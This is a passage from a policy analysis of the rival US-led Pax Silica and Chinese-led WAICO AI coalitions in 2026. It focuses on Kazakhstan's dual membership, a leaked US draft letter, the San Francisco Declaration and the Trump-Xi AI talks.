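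China would answer that Taiwan is part of China, so states cannot choose it as a separate partner. Most governments recognise only Beijing, and many of them trade with Taiwan and buy its chips. But the answer will satisfy only people who already accept China's claim to the island. China has also reacted to steps well short of recognition. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius under the name "Taiwanese". Lithuanian exporters then found that Chinese customs would not clear their goods, and the EU complained to the World Trade Organization. China denied using coercion, and the EU later let the case lapse without a ruling.

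The day before he answered The Paper, Lin had also set a general limit on countries' choice of partners. The US embassy in the Philippines had announced a centre on the island of Palawan to help Filipino fishermen report suspected illegal fishing. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Lin said China did not oppose normal cooperation between the US and the Philippines, but it "should not target any third party" or damage other countries' interests.

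American officials could use the same rule against WAICO, which one of them had already described as a Chinese design for "a competing vision". China's best reply is that criticism is not coercion, and Lin did not threaten the Philippines with any penalty. That distinction is sound, but it means that China also thinks governments may object to another state's choice of partners, so the two sides disagree about how much pressure is acceptable.

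### What Lin left out

Lin did not name the United States, although The Paper had named it in its question. He addressed his hopes to "all sides", which nominally includes China. He announced no countermeasure and did not mention WAICO, which Mao Ning had cited in June and China Daily had praised in its editorial.

Chinese officials had been much blunter on 27 July, when the commerce ministry accused the US of "a typical form of AI hegemony" for threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions. The ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that materially harmed China's interests, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026).

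Lin's restraint may partly reflect diplomacy, since Beijing had reason not to start a quarrel over a leaked draft. Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, and Xi was due to visit the US. Basic details of the planned AI talks were still uncertain, according to a South China Morning Post headline of 19 August listed in a Hoover Institution press digest.

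Yet on 24 August, with the visit closer, Lin condemned the American warning about Chinese suppliers as "blatant tech‑bullying and unilateral coercion". A US official had published that warning on the government's authority, whereas the letter was still an unsent draft that the State Department would not discuss. This difference probably explains the milder reply to the letter better than the visit does. The draft had not yet harmed China, and a specific threat would have committed Beijing to respond to a policy that Washington might still drop.

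Lin did not mention WAICO. American officials objected that a country could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative" and conflicting initiatives. Lin could have replied that WAICO does different work from Pax Silica and that its members may join any group they like. Without such a statement, a government that wanted to belong to both had only a general principle to quote to Washington.

Lin also offered nothing to countries that might lose American projects by refusing to choose. He could have cited Xi's July promises of 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. If some 130 developing countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year, which would hardly make up for a lost data centre or mineral-processing plant.

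## Kazakhstan and the other governments asked to choose, June to October 2026

Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groupings, had more at stake in the American draft than any other. It borders Russia to the north and China to the east. Since independence in 1991, its governments have tried to work with every major power without depending on any of them, an approach they call a multi-vector policy.

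### Two signatures in three weeks

On 25 June 2026 Zhaslan Madiyev, the deputy prime minister in charge of AI, signed the Declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement in Washington. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026) reports that he hoped for investment, technology transfer and new industries, including semiconductors, batteries and minerals processing. Processing matters most to both governments, because Kazakhstan earns more from refined metal than from ore and the US wants refineries outside China.

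Madiyev signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. This time he spoke less about equipment and more about influence over international rules. He said AI, like the internet and electricity, is infrastructure that every country will need. Kazakhstan also offered to host WAICO's first meeting in Astana and a regional office for Central Asia, according to Omirgazy (2026) in *Why Kazakhstan's WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*.

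President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev addressed the Shanghai conference the next day. RUSI quoted him as saying, "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", and he added that every state should have the chance to build its own digital infrastructure and institutions. Tokayev, who once served as a Soviet diplomat in Beijing, began in Mandarin. He sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN secretary-general. Officials settle seating and speaking order in advance, so Beijing evidently chose to honour a country that had joined an American coalition three weeks earlier. Kazakhstan could still leave the agreement unratified, but Beijing would notice if it did so after that reception.

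Both signatures supported Kazakhstan's existing domestic AI programme. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports, and its governments have promised for decades to reduce that share. Tokayev set up a presidential council on AI in May 2025, before China proposed WAICO or the US launched Pax Silica, and created an AI ministry that September. An AI law took effect in January 2026. According to RUSI, the government wants to use AI to improve how the state and the economy run, and to turn AI into an export industry. Kazakhstan makes hardly any of the technology this requires.

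### What each side supplies

Chips are Kazakhstan's closest tie to the United States. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. When Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited Astana in October, the Kazakh financial group Freedom Holding announced a $2 billion AI centre, according to AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026). Its first order is for up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, or about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server.

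The government's own plan is about forty times as large. In June the AI ministry and Kazakhtelecom, the main telecoms company, signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The partners plan a group of data centres at Ekibastuz, a city with coal mines and power stations. Madiyev says the site will have 100,000 processors and cost $10 billion. In October construction was under way, and the companies signed an initial agreement for one data centre.

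Madiyev plans to open 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027. If each processor needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that would power roughly 90,000. Electricity therefore looks less likely to delay the project than a lack of money or the need for American permission to import the chips.

The country's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, both use weights that Meta published. The US government cannot take those weights back, so in this case an American company provides the "sovereignty advantage" of open-weight models. Inception, which released Sherkala, belongs to Abu Dhabi's G42. Google has agreed to run part of its cloud service from Astana. Unlike downloaded weights, that service would stop if Google or the US government withdrew it.

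China's contribution is spread over more layers and is harder to add up. Huawei supplies mobile network equipment, and Kazakh cities use surveillance cameras from the Chinese makers Hikvision and Dahua. The German Marshall Fund's *Russia and China in Central Asia’s Technology Stack* (2025) warned that such projects were "deepening strategic dependencies on Beijing" while Western governments concentrated on railways, ports and pipelines. Replacing a city's cameras or a national phone network takes years, while a ministry can change its AI model in weeks.

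Kazakhstan has tried to limit this dependence in its internet links. Sending more traffic over China Telecom's route between Frankfurt and Hong Kong would make it less reliant on Russia, but Exclusive.kz, a Kazakh news site, warns that this could make it dependent on China instead. The government's $1.1 billion internet programme includes a cable under the Caspian Sea to Azerbaijan that would bypass both countries and is planned to be finished by the end of 2026.

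Chinese help with AI itself is mostly joint research and training. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) describes DeepBas, a joint project to build specialised water-management models, and a course in China where Kazakh space engineers learned to use AI and satellite data for disaster warnings. Water is scarce in much of Kazakhstan, so these projects could be very useful, but they cannot replace the hardware planned at Ekibastuz.

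### What Kazakhstan offers in return

Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors that year, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Nuclear fuel becomes part of the AI supply chain as AI data centres need more electricity.

The country also has a plant that turns uranium into fuel pellets and makes products from beryllium, tantalum and niobium, metals used in electronics and aerospace. Kazakhstan produces copper, titanium, silver, aluminium and zinc too. It is valuable partly because it lies on the Middle Corridor, a trade route from Central Asia across the Caspian to Europe that avoids Russia. Helberg mentioned both the minerals and the route when he welcomed Kazakhstan in June.

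A planned plant in Kazakhstan would produce 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal used in some chips. That is about 2% of world output, but China produces nearly all the rest, so the plant could be important to a buyer whom Beijing had refused an export licence.

### What leaving either grouping would cost

Most of this trade does not depend on membership in Pax Silica or WAICO. American reactor operators bought Kazakh uranium before Pax Silica existed, and Kazakhstan got its first H200s without belonging to it. Nobody needs to join WAICO to download a Chinese model. A country would therefore lose little by the act of leaving either group, and would lose more only if Washington or Beijing chose to retaliate.

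| Grouping left | Likely losses | Possible losses | What Kazakhstan would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | Working groups, the planned economic security zone, training with Stanford | Licences for new chips, investors in Ekibastuz | Installed chips, Meta's published weights, uranium customers |
| WAICO | A founding seat, the chance to host its first meeting and regional office | Joint research, Beijing's goodwill | Downloaded Chinese models, installed equipment |

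The worst outcome for Kazakhstan would be losing its chip licences, because Huawei could hardly equip a site of 100,000 processors while Chinese developers were short of chips themselves. The risk would continue after Ekibastuz opened. bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026) points out that AI chips need replacing every few years, so Kazakhstan would have to keep going back to American suppliers. But the published sentences of the draft letter do not mention licences, and American companies would also lose money if the project failed.

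Kazakhstan would appear to lose less by leaving WAICO, but doing so might cause more diplomatic damage. China is a neighbour and one of its largest trading partners, and Tokayev had just publicly supported Xi's project. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a policy of "double-hedging", in which Kazakhstan leans towards China to protect itself from Russia, and towards the US, Europe, Turkey and others to protect itself from both Russia and China. Moving away from China to please the US could therefore leave Kazakhstan more exposed to Russia.

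Kazakhstan has some leverage, because if Washington expelled it, Pax Silica would lose the sort of mineral supplier it was set up to find. But that leverage is limited, since the US can also buy minerals through bilateral deals. In November 2025, seven months before Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American company Cove Kaz Capital agreed to develop tungsten deposits there with the Kazakh state.

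### How Kazakhstan responded to the draft

The Kazakh government made no public comment in the first weeks after the Reuters story. Eurasianet still concluded that the government was disinclined to accept the American demand, partly because the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences had agreed on 18 August to build an AI platform for research. The agreement is weak evidence, since the academies signed it four days after the leak and had probably begun negotiating well before it.

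Washington may have raised the matter with Kazakhstan in person rather than through the letter. Азаттык Азия's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), an article by Radio Free Europe's Russian-language service for Central Asia, cites a report by the news site Cronos.Asia that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for the region, visited Astana in late August. Kapur reportedly expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The account is second-hand and does not include Kazakhstan's reply.

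Tokayev came closest to a public answer in an interview with Xinhua shortly before a regional summit in Bishkek. He said that AI should serve all humanity, that states should have fair access to technology, and that Kazakhstan's approach to this was in line with China's. He called WAICO a significant step towards coordinating countries' work on AI. His comments suggest that he was not about to leave it. But he was speaking to Chinese state media, and in the published remarks he did not say whether a country may belong to both groupings.

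Analysts disagreed about how much trouble Kazakhstan was in. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant quoted by Азаттык Азия, did not think joining both had been a mistake, but thought Astana had miscalculated by not expecting Washington to draw a red line. He suggested Kazakhstan could explain its position to the Americans and warned that pressure could backfire.

Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, expected pressure to fail. In The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (2026), he argued that Kazakhstan was probably closer to the Chinese approach because China offered open-source technology "without restrictions", while the US was moving away from it. Beijing's discussion of limits on its best models weakens that argument. He argued more convincingly that countries developing important mineral deposits together usually try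 to reach an agreement. He accepted that Kazakhstan still needs foreign hardware, which limits how firmly it can refuse.

In September, Haidar (2026) suggested in *Experts* that AI might make cooperation and compatible systems as strategically important as alignment with one power. This would suit Kazakhstan well. But Washington controls access to the chips, and compatible software doesn't help a data centre that cannot get them.

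Kazakhstan had not changed course by the end of October. It was still in both groupings on 22 October, according to RUSI, and had moved ahead with projects on both sides. The October deals suggest that its membership of WAICO had not yet deterred Nvidia or Firebird. They are weaker evidence of the US government's position, because it can still refuse a licence after a company has announced a sale.

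### Is Kazakhstan the only overlap?

Kazakhstan is the only one of the Declaration's 25 signatories among the 37 countries that SESEC lists as having signed the WAICO agreement by 7 August. The EU signed the Declaration, but none of its member states is on the SESEC list. Canada, Taiwan and Estonia, which Азаттык Азия names as observers in Pax Silica, are not on it either.

Omirgazy named Qatar, a Pax Silica member, as a founding signatory of WAICO, but this is doubtful. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counted 12 Asian and 10 African countries at the ceremony in Shanghai. SESEC's list has the same numbers if Russia counts as European. Adding Qatar to that list would make 13 Asian countries, and adding Egypt, which Omirgazy also named, would make 11 African ones.

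This comparison covers only the Declaration. The letter would also be addressed to a WAICO country that had signed only the looser AI Opportunity Statement, although that country would have no place in Pax Silica to lose.

### The UAE, Singapore, India and Uzbekistan

The United Arab Emirates had already faced a similar choice over equipment. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, had worked closely with Chinese suppliers. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not deepen its American partnerships while working with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips.

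G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company's decision is some evidence of state policy. In February 2026 G42 offered the US more reassurance by proposing a system that would use cryptography to track how its chips were used, instead of relying on occasional inspections, Middle East AI News reports. The UAE did not cut its wider political ties with China, and has belonged to the BRICS group since 2024. It gave up Chinese equipment in one company to get American chips, a narrower choice than giving up membership of Chinese-led organisations.

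In 2020, long before either AI grouping existed, Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, wrote in Foreign Affairs that countries in the region did not want to be forced to choose between the US and China. Singapore's technology policy has followed the same line. In November 2025 the government-funded programme AI Singapore released a version of its Southeast Asian language model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore signed the Pax Silica Declaration the following month, so it evidently saw no conflict between joining an American supply-chain initiative and using a Chinese model.

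India has been selective in its dealings with China. It banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020, after a deadly border clash. But in January 2025 its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host models from the Chinese company DeepSeek on Indian servers. India is also a founding member and the second-largest shareholder of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a development bank led by China.

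Foreign Minister Subrahmanyam Jaishankar defended this approach at a security conference in Munich in 2024. Asked about India's ties with both the US and Russia, he said others should admire India if it was smart enough to have several options. India has since moved closer to the US on AI supply chains. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in February 2026 and a further text in November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It has stayed out of WAICO, but it might still reject an American rule against joining.

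Uzbekistan was more direct. It had signed the WAICO agreement and also wanted closer cooperation with the US. On 24 August Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, said that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while China offered much cheaper open-source models. Eurasianet quoted him as adding, "And we would like to have access to both." Khodjaev risked little by saying this, since Uzbekistan had no seat in Pax Silica to lose. His statement also confirms that a government can find a cheap model useful and still be just as interested in American chips.

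### Can hedging survive an exclusive supplier?

Hedging works best when the two suppliers provide different things. Kazakhstan could work with the US on chips, infrastructure and minerals, and with China on training and international rules. Analysts cited by Азаттык Азия consider this division possible in theory. Working with both countries also protects against sudden decisions in either capital, such as Washington's June restriction on Anthropic's models.

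In an essay summarised by Asia Society, Helberg called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on strong partnerships with the US instead. This makes sense for a country that cannot afford its own AI stack, since duplicating everything is wasteful. But the partner then has to trust American policy for as long as the equipment lasts, and the June restriction gave partners a reason not to.

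Countries have also ignored American objections to a Chinese-led organisation before. In 2014 and 2015 the Obama administration urged its allies to stay out of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Britain joined anyway, followed by Germany, France, Italy, South Korea and Australia, and Washington did not punish them. The draft letter goes further than Obama's request because it attaches a penalty. Even so, WAICO looks more like that bank than like a supplier of sensitive equipment, and Kazakhstan could reasonably hope that Washington would eventually accept its membership.

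The argument against hedging is that it works only while both suppliers tolerate it. Britain decided in January 2020 to let Huawei supply part of its 5G network, despite strong American objections. In May the US restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology, and in July Britain banned new Huawei 5G equipment and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The export controls changed British policy after months of diplomatic pressure had failed. G42's decision also supports the argument, since the company valued American chips more than its Chinese partnerships.

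AI may make this problem worse than it was in oil or railways. *Kazakhstan's Multi-Vector Foreign Policy in Artificial Intelligence*, from the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, notes that AI depends increasingly on minerals, energy, data centres and chips. A country can sell oil to one power and buy trains from another without connecting the two. But a data centre with American chips and Chinese network equipment houses both suppliers' technology together, and each supplier may see the other as a security risk.

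In both American successes, Washington objected to particular equipment, controlled something the other side could not easily replace, and could check whether the equipment had been removed. The WAICO case lacks this combination, because membership does not by itself bring Chinese equipment into a data centre. The draft letter is therefore a weaker instrument than the export controls on Huawei, and Kazakhstan had good reason to keep both memberships while the letter was unsent.

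This would change if Washington made chip licences for Ekibastuz depend on leaving WAICO. Kazakhstan would then be risking a $10 billion project for a seat in an organisation that was not yet operating. It would probably look for a compromise, such as leaving the agreement unratified and attending as an observer, though Beijing would see that as a retreat.

The US has a more practical worry about sending chips to Kazakhstan, which is that Russian companies could use them. Sanctions have left Russia short of advanced processors, and many Russian companies operate freely in Central Asia. In late November Tokayev told Vladimir Putin that Sberbank and Yandex, two of Russia's main AI developers, were welcome in the Kazakh market. Leaving WAICO would not reduce that risk, but a tracking system like the one G42 proposed might, because it would let American officials check who was using the processors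 at Ekibastuz.

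## What Washington and Beijing did next, to December 2026

It is unclear whether the State Department ever sent the letter. *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) described it as unsent on 17 August, and there seem to be no later reports that officials sent, changed or dropped it. A letter to 35 governments would be hard to keep secret, especially after the draft had leaked, so Washington had probably not sent it in that form by early December.

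Officials may have delivered the message in person instead, as Paul Kapur reportedly did in Astana in late August. If he did, it had no visible effect on Kazakhstan, which was still in both groupings on 22 October.

Washington also had a diplomatic reason to wait. Trump met Xi in September and November, and an ultimatum about a Chinese organisation would have been awkward between the two meetings. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the US signed a new Pax Silica text with nine partners four days before the November meeting.

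### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, ten governments signed a new text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a "Founders Retreat" convened by Helberg. The signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, the UK and the US. They call economic security fundamental to national security and pledge to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure together, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department press release.

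Sensitive technologies include the goods, software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that AI supply chains depend on. The signatories are most concerned about technology that would give a hostile actor a large military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, transport, communications and energy networks, and the digital platforms that manage them. The dangers are disruption, hostile control, and leaks of the data passing through it.

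These definitions fit Washington's security concerns better than the draft letter did. The signatories treat hostile control of a port as a danger in itself, which addresses Helberg's worry about foreign-owned ports far more directly than a ban on joining WAICO would.

The definitions are also so broad that governments will have a lot of room to disagree about what they have promised to protect. A refined metal might count as sensitive if one country dominated the supply, although Helberg had played down the sensitivity of minerals in January.

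The signatories write of "super intelligence" where earlier American texts referred to AI. Trump and Xi had agreed on this term for the technology in September, the White House said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The change of name does not show that the signatories had more powerful systems in mind. (China's foreign ministry was still saying "artificial intelligence" in November.)

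To turn the text into practical work, the signatories proposed five working groups:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains across the AI stack
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

In January, Helberg had named working groups as a benefit of joining Pax Silica. Ten months later, these five were still only proposals, but they gave the coalition an agenda. Participants had complained in the summer that it lacked one.

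The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their policies on protecting technology, but each country still sets its own, so Japan and India can continue to apply different rules to the same Chinese supplier.

None of the published summaries mentions a ban on joining rival groupings. Journalists had covered the August draft widely and would probably have noticed one. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners", and an American official could argue that a government in a Chinese-led AI organisation is not aligned. But that argument would rest on one vague word, and the government could answer that it protects its ports and chips as well as anyone.

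### Why only ten governments signed

The ten signatories are the first ten governments that joined Pax Silica, from the seven at the launch to India in February 2026. This and the name of the retreat suggest that Helberg chose them by seniority. None of the ten had signed WAICO's founding agreement, so he did not need to choose them by their ties to it.

Maxwell (2026), in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*, cites a Bloomberg report that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to join the signatories within days. 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-written brief on a Chinese financial site, adds the European Commission. It is unclear whether any of them signed. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still referred to nine American partners, though it may have been describing only the ceremony. The EU could easily have needed longer, since its member governments had to authorise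 the Commission before it signed the original Declaration in June.

Kazakhstan was not among the ten or the four expected additions, and it is unclear whether Helberg invited it. Its absence is weak evidence of a penalty, because even with the additions, eleven of the 25 Pax Silica signatories would be missing, including Finland, Italy and Norway, which had not signed the WAICO agreement.

Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Panama are supposed to host an economic security zone, an industrial park and the cargo pilot, but none of them was among the ten. If the working group on security hubs starts by setting standards for such sites, the three countries with the most direct interest will have no say unless they sign later.

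### The fund, the Panama project and the Philippine hub

American funding was less certain than the announcements suggested. On 26 March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped private investors and other governments' investment funds would contribute too. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved, or how much the department had committed or spent.

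Congress first has to make the money available, then the department commits it in a contract or grant, and a project receives it only after that. Even the full $250 million would be small for this industry, about one-fortieth of the planned cost of the data centres at Ekibastuz. It could still help if it led larger investors to share the risk of, say, a minerals refinery that no bank would finance alone.

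The Panama cargo system had progressed further. Bureaucracy Times calls it the Silicon Highway, apparently another name for Pax Pass. It reports that on 12 August the State Department announced a competition for the contract, and that it took applications until 20 August. Tanner and colleagues dated the invitation to 1 July, so the August announcement may have been an update.

The competition's public listing gave the total funding as $0, although the department told applicants it had up to $50 million. The zero may be a clerical matter, and Bureaucracy Times does not treat it as proof that the money was missing. But by 17 November the publication had found no confirmed winner, no committed funds and no sign that the system was running. Bean had advised Washington to announce firm investments by Pax Silica's first anniversary on 12 December.

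Like WAICO, the project also raises the question of who sets the technical standards. The State Department left bidders to decide how the system should connect with other countries' customs software, so the winner's design could become the standard for every port that joins later. Customs officers would still decide under national law whether to admit a cargo. But a shipping company that failed to get trusted status might wait longer at the port, and it is not yet clear how it could challenge an error.

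In the Philippines, the main obstacle was local opposition. The government has agreed to develop an industrial hub at New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, on a site the size of about 3,000 football fields. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of people have protested and that a network of more than 70 organisations opposes Pax Silica. Opponents fear that the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Official estimates put its water use at up to 90 million litres a day, equal to the household use of 600,000 people at 150 litres each.

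None of these objections concerns China. A Philippine government could lose interest in Pax Silica because of them without considering WAICO. In that case, a rule against joining both would not help Washington keep the Philippines in Pax Silica.

### China's response to the declaration

The day after the signing, Bloomberg asked Mao Ning at the Chinese foreign ministry's briefing whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump, and whether China would raise it there. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and said there should be no "drawing lines along ideological differences or forming exclusive groupings". About the meeting, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

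Mao repeated the shared-asset line from Lin's August answer but left out most of the rest. Mao did not mention digital sovereignty, bloc confrontation or the right to choose partners, and did not accuse anyone of forcing countries to take sides. That accusation would have been hard to support, because nothing reported from the San Francisco text requires a government to choose sides.

Mao's objection was in one way broader than Lin's, because it applied to exclusive groupings in general. The Chinese version, which Yicai published from state television, uses the phrase "closed and exclusive small circles", the kind of language Wang Yi had used about American security groups in 2022. But Lin had said in August that all countries may decide whom to work with on AI, and the ten governments had done so.

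China's best answer is in its 2023 Initiative, which opposes exclusive groups meant to obstruct other countries' AI development. By that standard, the San Francisco signatories would be at fault only if they were trying to hold back China's AI development. Their plan to diversify suppliers could reduce Chinese companies' sales, but it would not prevent those companies from building AI.

State media were harsher after the presidents met. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security and of "politicizing and blockading the AI supply chain". The declaration brings no immediate trade restrictions, so "blockading" is an exaggeration.

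### WAICO after the signing

WAICO was still being set up. In November, four months after the ceremony in Shanghai, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that China had been the first to approve the founding agreement. It is unclear how many other governments had approved it by early December, or whether any more had signed since August, when the count was 37. WAICO's Council is very unlikely to have met formally before November, because no state had finished joining until then.

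This is a normal pace for a treaty organisation. Governments signed the founding agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in June 2015, China ratified it that November, and it took effect at the end of December. If WAICO followed a similar timetable, it would begin work around the start of 2027, so a lack of meetings in autumn 2026 would be weak evidence about its prospects.

The delay also gave Kazakhstan more time, because it was still not a member of WAICO unless it had since ratified the agreement.

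Europe remained outside WAICO. On 23 October the European Commission said the EU had received no formal invitation to join, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). European governments could apply without one, because WAICO is open to any state. But Beijing evidently was not making a formal effort to recruit the whole bloc, even though a European member would have helped it argue that WAICO is more than a group of developing countries.

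### Talks between Trump and Xi

While the two groupings competed for members, Washington and Beijing were also cooperating. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, CBS News reported. They met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual APEC summit. Before the summit, China's foreign ministry said it hoped for practical results on AI, among other subjects (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

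In the week before the summit, American reports alleged that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive. The BBC asked China's foreign ministry how China would react if Washington responded by restricting technology exports further. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US should stop "fabricating" spy stories as "a pretext for imposing technology restrictions" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 12, 2026*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the US did tighten its rules on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the presidents met. The outlet is a weak source, but if it is right, Washington had moved closer to the caution it was asking of its partners.

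Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen was friendly. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them holding hands and briefly hugging, though they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

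On AI, BigGo Finance says Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for safety. The clearest commitment came the next day, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers many more military decisions but is much vaguer, since a person can be "involved" by approving a computer's list of targets in a few seconds.

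A government that had received the American message could fairly ask why it should avoid a Chinese AI organisation while the US president was making AI agreements with Xi. Washington can reasonably reply that rivals often negotiate to reduce a shared danger, as the US and the Soviet Union did over nuclear weapons, without pooling their technology. This is a weaker reason to avoid WAICO's training courses, which involve little sensitive technology.

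### Chinese models inside American companies

Trump's policy on regulating AI was closer to the AI Opportunity Statement than to any idea of global governance. On the day he met Xi, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). This position is compatible with "minimum guardrails" if they stay minimal, but it is harder to reconcile with the June order on Anthropic's models.

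The remark makes clearer how the two offers differ for countries choosing between the groupings. Washington offers technology and investment and asks for light regulation, while Beijing offers a seat in an organisation that is meant to help write rules. A government that wants strong international rules on AI will not get them from Pax Silica, and may not get them from WAICO either, because WAICO's first priorities are training and matching buyers with suppliers.

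A day later, a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees showed how hard it would be to keep other countries away from Chinese AI. It found that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Examples included Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

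Some of these companies choose Chinese models even though they can buy the best American ones without an export licence or fear that Washington will cut off foreigners. A health ministry in Zambia or a startup in Almaty has less money and more reason to worry about losing access, so it has a stronger case for doing the same.

The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. One office can replace a single model much faster, but the warning makes sense for an economy in which thousands of products depend on these models. Washington can also fairly answer the charge of hypocrisy by pointing out that the chairs criticised American companies as well as foreign governments.

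The chairs recommended barring Chinese models only from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would leave Airbnb free to use one for customer service. The draft letter did not ask governments to give up Chinese models, but in August a US official had urged countries in the Americas to replace Chinese technology suppliers. Washington will find it hard to ask foreign companies to accept a wider ban than the one the chairs proposed at home. It could more credibly ask partners for the same limits, which would also fit the San Francisco signatories' concern with critical infrastructure.

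The chairs also recommended building up American open models, which may be the more useful idea abroad. After the June restriction, many governments would rather have a model that Washington could not switch off than another assurance about trusted partners.
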